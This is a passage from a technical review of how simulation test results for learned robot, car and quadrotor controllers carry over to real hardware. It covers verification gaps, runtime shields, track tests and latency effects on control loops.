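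This is much less evidence than the race car's 240 runs. But the claim is also much weaker, since a single real collision in the predicted scene is enough to confirm that the fault exists. The video is decent evidence that some of the faults the verifier found are real, but it can't show what share of them are.

There are good reasons to expect the collision faults to carry over to the real robot. The query covers sensor readings directly, whereas the race car's proof started from positions in a modelled hallway and had to calculate what the laser would measure. A counterexample is a list of nine numbers, and a tester can recreate it by placing a box at the right distance along each beam and the target in the right place. The network on the robot then receives nearly the same numbers and computes the same function. The query needs almost no plant model beyond the length of a forward step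 and the shape of the robot, which are easy to measure. Motor lag and wheel slip matter little because the robot has a top speed of 0.22 metres per second and moves 5 centimetres at a time.

The robot's real sensor readings never exactly match those in the counterexample. But the queries count a violation only if it exceeds a small margin, which probably helps the faults still occur when there is a little sensor noise.

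The loops depend more on the machine. An endless loop requires the robot to turn by exactly 30 degrees each time, so that its readings repeat. If the wheels slip by a degree per turn, the readings drift and the network may eventually choose a different action. Small changes in the surroundings can also break a loop. Amir and colleagues describe a simulated robot that is stuck alternating between left and right turns, but reaches its target once they add an obstacle 30 degrees to its left. A real robot may therefore escape a loop that is infinite in the model, but if it takes a minute to do so, it still navigates poorly.

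### What a pass leaves open

An UNSAT result for a collision query covers only one step, so passing all three queries does not prove that a whole drive is free of collisions. The forward query applies only when the other six beams are clear to at least 20 centimetres. If a robot faces a flat wall 20 centimetres away, the wall is too far off for the query to apply, so the network may move the robot forward to 15 centimetres. At that distance, the beams on either side of the front one measure 15 / cos 30°, or about 17 centimetres. That is less than 20 centimetres, so the query still doesn't apply, and the network may drive the robot into the wall without violating anything the verifier checked.

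Another gap is that thin obstacles can go undetected. At a distance of 18.5 centimetres, neighbouring beams are nearly 10 centimetres apart, so a table leg can fit between them. The margin makes counterexamples more robust, but it also makes passes less conclusive, because a network with an UNSAT result may still have violations smaller than the margin.

Reflections can also make the precondition false by making a nearby obstacle read as open space, as they did for the race car. The UNSAT result then doesn't apply.

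### Training the faults away

Some of the same researchers tried to remove such faults during training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) wrote three rules for the TurtleBot as small programs that monitor its actions. The first forbids turning right immediately after turning left, or left immediately after right. The second forbids turning through more than 180 degrees, and the third forbids turning away from a target when the path to it is clear. Each time the network broke a rule, the training algorithm added to a penalty, and it adjusted the penalty's weight as training went on.

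In simulation, back-and-forth turns fell from about 13 per run to almost none, and the success rate rose from 87% to 95%. But Marabou found that 22 of the 60 networks trained with the rules could still break the back-and-forth rule, as could all 60 trained without them.

Corsi and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the physical TurtleBot behaved similarly to the simulated one. They also describe the verified networks as safe to deploy in any environment. That claim is too strong, because none of the three rules is about collisions, and they concede elsewhere that the method does not completely guarantee safety.

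### Checking while the robot drives

Another way to cover more than one step is to compute the reachable set during the drive, starting from the robot's current position. *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for a simulated TurtleBot. They trained a network to imitate an expert's left turn in an empty arena, then put obstacles in its way. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express computed a region containing every position the robot could reach over the next ten steps. If this region touched an obstacle, a hand-written controller took over and steered around it until the network's path was clear again.

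The proof has to finish before the robot needs it, which limits how many steps ahead it can cover. Longer look-aheads took more computing time and made the enclosure looser, so the backup controller drove 32% of the time with thirty steps, compared with 27% with ten.

Yang and colleagues ran every experiment in a simulator, and in their plant model the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed and turning rate. They assume that the backup controller is safe. The check can only keep the robot away from obstacles that the LiDAR has detected.

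*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* tested a related design on a real robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2. A shield, a program that can override the network's command, backs up the verified safety module. Offline verification left 22.9% of the module's input space uncertified, and the shield intervened on 7.8% of steps on the real robot. The robot never collided in 18 indoor runs with the shield on, but collided in 27.8% of runs with it off (5 runs, if there were also 18). It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. The shield seems to help, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

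In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) tested a TurtleBot3 controller instead of proving properties of its network. They recorded 100 runs in simulation and checked each against rules with time limits, such as "after a sharp turn begins, straighten out within 50 time steps". After they changed the reward and trained the controller further, the share of runs that satisfied the sharp-turn rule rose from 9% to 36%, and the share that reached the goal in time rose from 18% to 54%.

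Both versions of the controller reached the goal on the physical robot, and the retrained one took a smoother path. But the real robot turned more often than the simulated one, so it did worse on the behaviour the retraining was meant to improve. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation in the real-world trial. That figure matches the rise from 9% to 36%, which appears to come from the simulated runs, and the description of the hardware trial contains no measurements.

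Sakano and colleagues don't identify the cause of the extra turns. They had halved the robot's speed to suit a smaller room, so if the controller kept issuing commands at the same rate, it issued twice as many per metre as it had in training. The slower speed might explain some of the extra turns, even if the simulator was accurate.

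## A full-size autonomous car: simulated verdicts repeated on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a full-size car and a moving pedestrian dummy. They searched for dangerous encounters in a simulator, picked seven tests, and ran them at GoMentum Station, a test site for autonomous vehicles in Concord, California. Two of the tests were unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 track runs were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five tests were safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs (93.3%) were safe.

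The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo divides driving into stages, whereas the race car's controller is a single network that turns sensor readings into steering commands. A perception stage finds the objects around the car, a prediction stage estimates where they will go, and a planning stage decides what the car should do. The learned parts are mainly in perception and prediction, where, for example, deep neural networks detect obstacles in the LiDAR data. The study therefore tests a learned controller only in part, and hand-written code may be the cause of an unsafe run.

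The word "formal" in the title refers to the team's precise specification of the scenario and the safety property. The team did not prove anything about the car, so in this report's terms Apollo was simulation-tested, with a search to guide the tests.

### From 1,294 simulated encounters to seven tests

The team drove around the site collecting LiDAR scans and photographs, and built a digital copy of it that included the bumps and cracks in the road. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross in front of it, stops partway, and then walks on. Three numbers vary from test to test:

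- the start delay, which is the time between the car setting off and the pedestrian setting off (7 to 15 seconds);
- the distance the pedestrian walks, at 1 metre per second, before stopping (4 to 7 metres);
- the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

Fremont and colleagues wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes and how likely each one is. They wrote the safety property in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time:

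G(dist > 2.5 m)

G means "at every moment", and dist is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the property allows very little room in front. It also gives each run a numerical margin:

ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5 m

A run with a ρ of 3 had three metres to spare, and a run with a negative ρ was unsafe.

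The open-source tool VerifAI then drew 1,294 tests from the three ranges, ran them in the simulator and recorded ρ for each. About 2% were unsafe, so seven tests picked at random would have had about an 87% chance of including no simulated failure. The choice of tests matters because track tests take so much work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

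The team plotted the margins against the three numbers and chose three kinds of test. The failing tests, F1 and F2, came from the main cluster of unsafe tests, in which the pedestrian stopped after a short walk. The marginal tests, M1 to M3, were safe but had unsafe neighbours, so a small error in reproducing them might make them fail. The safe tests, S1 and S2, had safe neighbours. Other unsafe tests had long start delays, but these were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

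### What happened on the track

A motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The team wanted the platform to start when the car reached a set distance, but the equipment couldn't do that. Instead, someone started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand when time ran out.

| Test | Start delay (s) | Walk before pause (m) | Pause (s) | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
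|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 8.50 | 4.23 | 2.13 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 8.77 | 5.02 | 1.96 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
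| S2 | 8.39 | 6.33 | 2.50 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The simulated verdicts did help predict what happened on the track. Unsafe runs were about nine times as common in F1 and F2 as in the other five tests. Repeats of one test aren't independent, so it is safer to count tests than runs, but the verdicts still seem better than chance. Of the seven tests, F1 and F2 had the highest shares of unsafe track runs, which would have had a 1 in 21 chance of happening if the verdicts had no predictive value.

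The distances transferred much less well. In M3, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but in one track run it came within 1.94 metres, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. Across the five runs of M2, the distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. The car kept further away than it had in simulation in 17 of the 23 runs, so the simulator was usually conservative. But the six exceptions include a run of S1, which was supposed to be one of the safest tests, that came within 29 centimetres of a violation.

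The near miss in M3 is the study's only transfer failure by the definition used for these cases, since the simulator had predicted the other five unsafe runs. M3 had a larger simulated margin than S1, so ranking the tests by ρ would have put M3 among the safest. The tests with similar settings were a better indication of the risk. M3 differs from F1 by about half a second of start delay and 40 centimetres of walking, although its pause is much shorter. A person releasing a dummy by hand could easily be half a second early or late.

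The margin is also a crude measure of how bad a run was, because a car is much longer than it is wide. A pedestrian 2 metres from the car's centre is touching the bumper if they are in front, but has about a metre of clearance if they are at the side. The smallest distance in the run with the collision was 2.06 metres, while a run of F2 reached 1.58 metres without a collision.

### Where the differences came from

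Fremont and colleagues list several possible sources of the discrepancies. GPS error could make the car start from a slightly different place. The simulator's physics or the timing of the dummy could be inaccurate. The simulated LiDAR produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulator's camera images were synthetic. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which could change its timing.

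To remove differences in the dummy's timing from the comparison, the team took four track runs with good GPS records, worked out when the dummy had actually moved, and simulated each encounter five more times with that timing. The simulated and real paths looked similar but did not match. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. Apollo also did not drive when placed at the real car's exact starting position, so the team had to move the simulated start slightly.

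They measured the mismatch with the Skorokhod distance, which is roughly the worst disagreement between two paths in position or in time. If one path is a metre off at a single point, or runs a second late throughout, the distance is 1. The distance between the real car and its new simulations averaged 5 to 11, depending on the run. The mismatch averaged along the whole path was only about 1.

The worst-case figure matters because a small Skorokhod distance would let a guarantee from the simulator apply on the track. If the simulated and real paths can never differ by more than a metre, a run with a two-metre safety margin in simulation should also be safe in reality. But the largest simulated margin in the seven tests was 3.45 metres, and every measured distance was larger than that. Fremont and colleagues accept that their simulator was too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real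 car.

Some of the variation came from the driving software rather than the physical world. Five simulations of the same encounter differed from one another by a Skorokhod distance of 1 to 4, although the simulator was deterministic, so either Apollo or its connection to the simulator was introducing randomness. The paper suggests preferring tests whose simulated repeats agree, since those are more likely to repeat on the track. That seems sensible, but it would also steer testers away from situations where the software behaves erratically, which are surely worth knowing about.

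The team then replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to see what Apollo had done. Before the collision, the car braked and then inched forward several times while the dummy paused, and Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In a run of F2, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it treated driving on as safe. In the other four runs, including the near miss in M3, the planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

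On this reading, the learned parts were directly at fault in only two of the six unsafe runs. The paper presents these causes as hypotheses. A planner might also waver because the predictions it receives keep changing. M3's near miss was not among the four runs simulated again, so it is unclear whether the simulator was wrong about that encounter or the dummy moved at the wrong time.

### Hundreds of paired runs on a small car

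Twenty-three runs are too few to estimate how often a simulated verdict holds. A toy-sized car is cheaper to crash, and in *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) report 642 one-lap runs with one, half simulated and half real. Their Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale vehicle with a camera, drove at up to 1.4 metres per second around an 11-metre track, and they built a matching track in the simulator. They tested three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which compute a steering angle from camera images and were trained to imitate a human driver.

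Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones, so the simulated car and the real car ran networks with different weights. The study therefore compares test results in two environments without moving a finished controller from one to the other. This is an important limitation because some of the disagreement may come from the training data and not from errors in the simulator.

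On clean images, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The distributions of steering angles in simulation and in the real world were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the road differed, and the real car's path was more jagged. The real car had no position sensor, so the researchers estimated its position from the camera images using another network, with an average error of about 2.3 centimetres. They note that without this estimate they would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour transferred well.

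They then corrupted the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. Each run received a severity score based on whether the car left the road, whether it got back, and how early this happened. The simulated and real runs had the same score in 165 of the 285 pairs (58%). The real run was worse in 76 pairs (27%) and the simulated run in 44 (15%). The car left the track for good in 152 simulated runs and 191 real ones.

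Deliberate attacks had the opposite result. Stocco and colleagues added a faint pattern to every image, computed to push the steering to one side. In 20 of the 36 pairs the severity was the same, and in the other 16 the simulated run was worse. Under attack, the Chauffeur network stayed on the road in all 12 runs on the real track but in only 4 of 12 in simulation. The researchers think the natural noise in real images weakens the pattern. The simulator therefore understated the effect of ordinary image faults and overstated the effect of attacks, so no single correction factor would fix its results.

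The pairs in which the simulated run went well matter most for safety. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 such pairs in their analysis, or 29%. That is much worse than one unsafe run in 15 at GoMentum, but the tests are too different to compare directly, because heavy image corruption gives a network inputs very unlike its training data.

The researchers also found a way to identify which simulated passes were doubtful. During a simulated run, the network processed each image many times with a random selection of its neurons switched off, and the spread of the resulting steering angles served as a measure of its uncertainty. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have required 42 runs on the real track instead of 86, and would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports 5% missed failures, but that figure divides the four misses by all 86 passes. All four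 were severe failures, in which the car left the track for good. There were 21 severe failures in total, so the method missed 19% of them.

Stocco and colleagues suspect several causes for the gap, including surface friction, battery voltage, sudden changes in brightness and the delay between a steering prediction and the movement of the wheels. They didn't vary these one at a time, but they recharged the battery whenever it fell below 11.8 volts because they had found that a lower voltage made the car drive badly.

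### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) came closer to isolating the causes in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They again used a Donkey Car, now with a depth sensor as well as a camera, and tested it in four ways. In pure simulation, everything is virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives around a room while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects drawn into it. They compared these three with the fourth, ordinary real runs.

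One of the two driving systems was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images, with the same weights in every kind of test. The other was a modular system that found obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points and then planned a path around them. It is a useful contrast because it had no learned perception. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| System and scenario | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
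|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

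Pure simulation gave the wrong verdict in three of the six rows. At the bend, a network that failed in simulation drove perfectly in reality, while a modular system that passed in simulation failed half the time in reality. In the unfamiliar room, a network that passed in simulation failed every real run.

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the network's simulated failures at the bend to images that were too unlike its training data. They think the network passed in the simulated version of the new room because the simulator left out the visual changes that impaired its driving in the real one. These explanations are somewhat hard to reconcile, since the simulated images of the new room were also unlike the training data, and three runs provide little evidence.

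The cause of the modular system's failures is much clearer. When the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs at the bend both in simulation and in reality. The largest mismatch between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The real LiDAR perception was therefore causing the failures, which had not shown up in simulation because the simulated readings were too clean.

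The simulator also modelled the car's motion poorly. The real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres on left turns, and the simulated radius was 0.81 metres too small. The error on right turns was only 0.16 metres, probably because someone had calibrated the simulated car on right turns. These errors didn't change the verdict once the planner had the obstacles' positions. But a slow car on a flat floor has time to correct its path, so this result may not hold for faster machines.

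Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but this is less impressive because the car's motion and most of the sensor data were real. Mixed reality also needs a physical car and a room fitted with motion-capture cameras, so it can't replace the thousands of cheap runs that make simulation attractive.

Comparisons like these remain scarce for full-size vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of them, but only 34 of the 235 report a safety outcome such as a collision rate. The reviewers want researchers to publish paired simulated and physical runs with a full table of passes and failures, so readers can distinguish false confidence (a pass in simulation and a failure in reality) from false alarms (the reverse). For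 GoMentum, that table would show 14 runs safe in both settings, 5 unsafe in both, 3 false alarms and 1 case of false confidence.

Assessment bodies already accept some simulated evidence. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a virtual testing protocol that requires physical checks of the simulation. According to the same review, the protocol also allows idealised perception. This is reasonable for testing braking and steering, but in the small-car experiments, none of the modular system's four failures at the bend appeared with idealised sensor data.

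## Quadrotor networks that command the motors directly: latency and motor lag

A quadrotor has much less time to recover from a late command than a slow car on a flat floor, because nothing pushes it back upright when it tilts. If the thrust from its four rotors is unbalanced, it rotates faster and faster until a new command stops it.

*A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared networks that differed only in what they commanded. In a simulator that matched the training simulator, networks that set the thrust of each rotor followed a fast racing track about as closely as networks that set the total thrust and the drone's rotation speeds. On the real quadrotor, which had a communication latency of 60 milliseconds, the researchers could not deploy the rotor-thrust networks, while the other networks flew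 at over 45 kilometres per hour.

These networks were simulation-tested, as were the other quadrotor networks discussed below.

### Three ways to command a quadrotor

A quadrotor's propellers are fixed to its frame. It climbs by speeding up all four, and it moves sideways by speeding up those on one side, which tilts it so that part of the thrust points sideways. A motor command therefore affects position only through several steps. It changes the rotor's speed, which changes the thrust and torque, and these change in turn how fast the quadrotor rotates, its tilt, its velocity and its position. A network can command the motors directly, or it can set a target for any of the later quantities and leave conventional software to work out the motor commands.

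Kaufmann and colleagues' networks each output four numbers, with one of three meanings:

- the thrust of each rotor, with no other controller in between;
- the total thrust and the three body rates, which are the speeds of rotation around the drone's own axes;
- the velocity in three directions and the rate of turning left or right.

Body-rate commands need a rate controller, a small conventional program on the drone. Suppose the network commands a roll of 2 radians per second and the drone's gyroscope measures 1.6. The rate controller raises the thrust on one side and lowers it on the other, measures again a few milliseconds later, and keeps adjusting until the drone rolls at 2. A drone that is harder to rotate than the model predicts gets a larger correction, so the network doesn't need an exact value for the drone's inertia. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025)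 describes a typical arrangement in which the network issues 50 commands per second and the rate controller runs 500 times per second, making ten corrections for each command.

When a network outputs velocity commands, conventional software handles even more of the control, including choosing the drone's tilt. A network that commands rotor thrust directly has no such software beneath it, so it must compensate for every error in the model of the drone's rotation itself.

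*Learning to Fly in Seconds* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023) lists the physical quantities that matter at each level of control. A controller that commands thrust and body rates depends only on the drone's mass. One that commands torques also depends on the drone's inertia, and one that commands rotor thrusts depends on its geometry as well. A controller that commands rotor speeds also depends on the curves that relate speed to thrust and torque. At the level of motor commands, motor lag matters too, and below that, so does the battery level.

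### The benchmark in simulation

Kaufmann and colleagues trained ten networks for each interface with proximal policy optimization, on more than 600 flight paths. The networks had the same layers and issued 50 commands per second. The training simulator included motor lag, so each rotor approached its commanded speed gradually, but it used a simple formula for air resistance.

The researchers also tested two versions of model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that involves no learning. MPC uses the plant equations to plan the next moments of flight, carries out the plan's first command, then plans again. One version commanded rotor thrusts, and the other commanded thrust and body rates.

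The matched test used the same simulator as training. The mismatched test used a simulator that modelled the air flow around the propeller blades, using data from real flights, and delayed every command by 20 milliseconds. The table gives the average distance in centimetres from the intended path.

| Path (top speed) | Rotor-thrust networks, matched | Body-rate networks, matched | Rotor-thrust networks, mismatched | Body-rate networks, mismatched | Rotor-thrust MPC, mismatched | Body-rate MPC, mismatched |
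|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 1.0 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Random A (3.9 m/s) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Random B (6.4 m/s) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Random C (8.9 m/s) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| Race A (10.5 m/s) | 5.0 | 5.0 | crash | 5.6 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Race B (12.0 m/s) | 7.1 | 6.9 | crash | 10.0 | crash | 6.3 |
| Split-S (12.4 m/s) | 3.5 | 6.6 | crash | 6.9 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
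| Race C (14.2 m/s) | 9.2 | 12.3 | crash | 14.9 | crash | 7.5 |

In the matched simulator, networks that commanded rotor thrusts performed about as well as those that commanded body rates. On the fastest track, the rotor-thrust networks were slightly better, with an error of 9.2 centimetres against 12.3. The velocity networks had an error of nearly 2 metres on that track, because their commands don't reflect what the drone can physically do.

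In the mismatched simulator, at least one of the ten rotor-thrust networks crashed on each of the four fastest tracks. The table marks these results only as "Crash", so it doesn't show how many networks failed. No body-rate network crashed.

The aerodynamics, the delay and the networks all changed between the two tests, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to any one of them. For the mismatched test, Kaufmann and colleagues used networks trained with domain randomization, which varied properties such as the drone's mass and inertia by up to 30%. The rotor-thrust networks learned less well under randomization, so some of the rise in their hover error, from 1.0 to 11.3 centimetres, may come from the training rather than the new simulator.

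A separate test varied only the delay, on three paths of increasing difficulty. The rotor-thrust networks tolerated delay the least. The body-rate networks could hover with up to 60 milliseconds of delay without noticeably losing accuracy, but the same delay made them crash on a racing path. A rate controller therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The MPC results suggest that the interface contributes more to the failures than learning does. With the same plant equations, MPC crashed on two tracks when it commanded rotor thrusts and on none when it commanded body rates. Learning may still contribute, because in the mismatched simulator the rotor-thrust networks hovered about eleven times less accurately than rotor-thrust MPC and crashed on two tracks that MPC completed. The crash comparison slightly favors MPC, though, because a crash by any one of ten networks counted against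 the whole group, and MPC also issued commands twice as often.

### What 60 milliseconds does to a feedback loop

A simple example shows why latency is so harmful to fast control. Suppose a drone is rolling at 1 radian per second, and a controller tries to stop it with an angular acceleration proportional to the measured roll rate:

dr/dt = −k · r(t − T)

Here r is the roll rate, T is the latency, and k is the gain, which determines how quickly the loop responds. Without latency, the rotation dies away smoothly, and a larger k stops it sooner.

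Now let T be 0.06 seconds. With k = 10, the roll rate doesn't change for the first 60 milliseconds. It then falls to 0.4 radians per second by 120 milliseconds, overshoots to about 0.12 in the other direction, and settles. With k = 30, the controller is still responding to the original roll after the drone has stopped rolling. By about 150 milliseconds the drone is rolling the other way at 1.3 radians per second, faster than it was at the start, and each later swing is larger than the one before.

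The phase margin measures how close a loop is to this kind of instability. When a drone rocks back and forth, the controller's corrections lag behind the motion. Engineers express this phase lag in degrees, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of rocking. Corrections that normally oppose the motion will reinforce it if they arrive half a cycle (180 degrees) late. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop could take before reaching that point, calculated at the crossover frequency, where a disturbance that travels once around the loop returns at its original size.

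Latency adds a lag equal to the crossover frequency times the delay. For a loop that responds at 10 radians per second, the loss is

10 · 0.06 = 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees

In the roll example, the crossover frequency equals k, and the margin without latency is 90 degrees. A common rule of thumb is to keep at least 45 degrees. With k = 10, latency leaves about 56 degrees. With k = 30, it removes 103 degrees, so the margin is negative and the swings grow. A delay of 20 milliseconds would reduce the margin at k = 10 by only about 11 degrees. But a network that issues 50 commands per second also holds each one for 20 milliseconds, which acts like about 10 milliseconds of extra delay.

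This explains much of the difference between the interfaces. With rotor-thrust commands, the network itself must stabilize the drone's rotation, so the 60 milliseconds of latency delay the fastest loop. With body-rate commands, the gyroscope, rate controller and motors form that loop on the drone, and the latency affects only the slower loop that controls tilt and movement. If the slower loop responds at 3 radians per second, it loses about 10 degrees of phase margin. Racing requires a faster response, which reduces the phase margin further. This is consistent with the crash at 60 milliseconds in the delay test. These figures are only a rough guide because a neural network has no single fixed gain.

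### On the real quadrotor

Kaufmann and colleagues say they could not deploy the rotor-thrust networks because of the 60-millisecond latency and the networks' sensitivity to delay. They report no flights with these networks, so the evidence is their judgment that the controller was unusable, not a recorded crash. The failure was partly foreseeable because the problem appeared in the delay test, though not in the matched simulator.

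The published list of randomized properties includes mass, inertia, gravity and drag, but not delay. The benchmark therefore shows how latency affects rotor-thrust networks trained without it. It does not test whether such networks can learn to handle latency, and later work suggests that they often can.

The body-rate networks flew every path, including a racing path, with accelerations of up to 3 g. This is somewhat inconsistent with the delay test, where 60 milliseconds of latency made them crash while racing, but the real racing path may have been easier.

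They were much less accurate in real flight than in simulation. On Random C, the average error was 47.8 centimetres, compared with 2.6 centimetres in the mismatched simulator. On the racing path, it was 53 centimetres, compared with 20 centimetres for body-rate MPC and about 2 metres for the velocity networks. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to battery voltage, inaccurate thrust curves and an uneven distribution of mass.

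Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the rate controller contributes. Their drone gets up from the ground, even from upside down, by running its propellers in reverse. The rate controller estimates the torque that the motors are producing now and corrects it by the difference between the desired and the measured angular acceleration:

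new torque = current torque + K · (desired acceleration − measured acceleration)

A gust changes the measured acceleration, so the controller cancels the gust's effect without a model of wind. On the real drone, the network recovered in 26 of 30 trials with this controller and in 19 of 30 with a simpler rate controller that lacked this correction. The trials included some with wind and some with added weight. The difference was largest with added weight, where the network recovered in 8 of 10 trials with the correction and 4 of 10 without it.

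In simulation, Zhao and colleagues also trained a network that commanded the four rotor speeds directly. It recovered in 69% of runs, compared with 95% for the network that commanded thrust and body rates. Direct motor control was harder to learn, at least with the same amount of training. The gap is not a transfer failure, because both networks trained in a simulator that included motor lag and a one-step communication delay.

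### Motors take time to change speed

Latency postpones the whole response to a command. With motor lag, the rotor starts to respond at once but takes time to reach the new speed. Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, simulate this with the equation

w(t) = w(t−1) + (4 · dt / T) · (c(t) − w(t−1))

where w is the rotor speed, c is the commanded speed, dt is the length of a time step, and T is the settling time, after which the rotor is within 2% of its target. With T = 0.15 seconds and steps of 5 milliseconds, the rotor closes about 13% of the remaining gap in each step.

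Other researchers describe the lag with a time constant, the time a rotor needs to complete 63% of a commanded change. For a time constant τ and a crossover frequency ω, the lost phase is arctan(ω · τ). *E2E-Fly* (2026) gives a time constant of 0.035 seconds for its quadrotor, which would reduce the phase by about 19 degrees in a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) uses 0.076 seconds, which would reduce it by about 37 degrees in the same loop. Unlike latency, this kind of lag can never reduce the phase by more than 90 degrees, but it also weakens the rotor's response to rapid changes.

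Molchanov and colleagues tested whether a network needs to be trained with simulated motor lag. Their networks commanded the thrust of each rotor on a Crazyflie, a 27-gram research quadrotor, as it flew a figure-eight at up to 1.6 metres per second. The network trained without lag overshot frequently and had an average position error of 0.21 metres, compared with 0.19 metres for the one trained with it. A network trained without sensor and motor noise had an error of 0.24 metres.

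These differences are small, and each figure comes from one network, which the team chose from five partly by watching how smoothly it flew in simulation. Simulating the lag did not help on two heavier drones. On one, the error was 0.21 metres with or without it. On the other, the network trained without lag did slightly better, with an error of 0.42 metres against 0.47. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that simulating the lag made very little difference to tracking, and their data support that for gentle flight.

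The lag value may not need to be very accurate either. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann and colleagues also use 0.15 seconds for a Crazyflie, but as the time constant. Molchanov and colleagues use it as the settling time, which corresponds to a time constant of just under 0.04 seconds. The two teams' lags for the same type of drone therefore differed by a factor of about four, and both teams' networks flew.

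Delay in the measurements seems to have mattered more. Molchanov and colleagues removed a software filter from the gyroscope signal and loosened a hardware one, which made the readings noisier but less delayed. They report that this significantly reduced the drone's oscillations. Their network also ran on the drone, so its motor commands did not have to cross a radio link. That is probably the main reason it could command rotor thrusts when the networks in Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark could not.

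### Commands that oscillate

A network can keep a drone on course and still damage its motors. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a racing quadrotor on which a network replaced the rate controller. The network took the rotation speeds a human pilot requested and sent a signal to each motor. Neuroflight, an earlier system from the same research group, had trained such networks in simulation. A companion paper, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), reports that only one of dozens of those networks was controllable on the real drone.

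Even that network sent the motors an oscillating signal, with a peak at about 330 cycles per second. The researchers had to cut their tests short because the motors overheated and could have been destroyed. Radio latency can't explain the oscillation, because the networks ran on the drone.

The oscillation hardly showed in the drone's path. When the commanded speed oscillates 330 times per second, the speed of a rotor with a time constant of 0.035 seconds swings by only about 1.4% as much as the command. The motor still draws extra current in response to the oscillating command, and that energy becomes heat.

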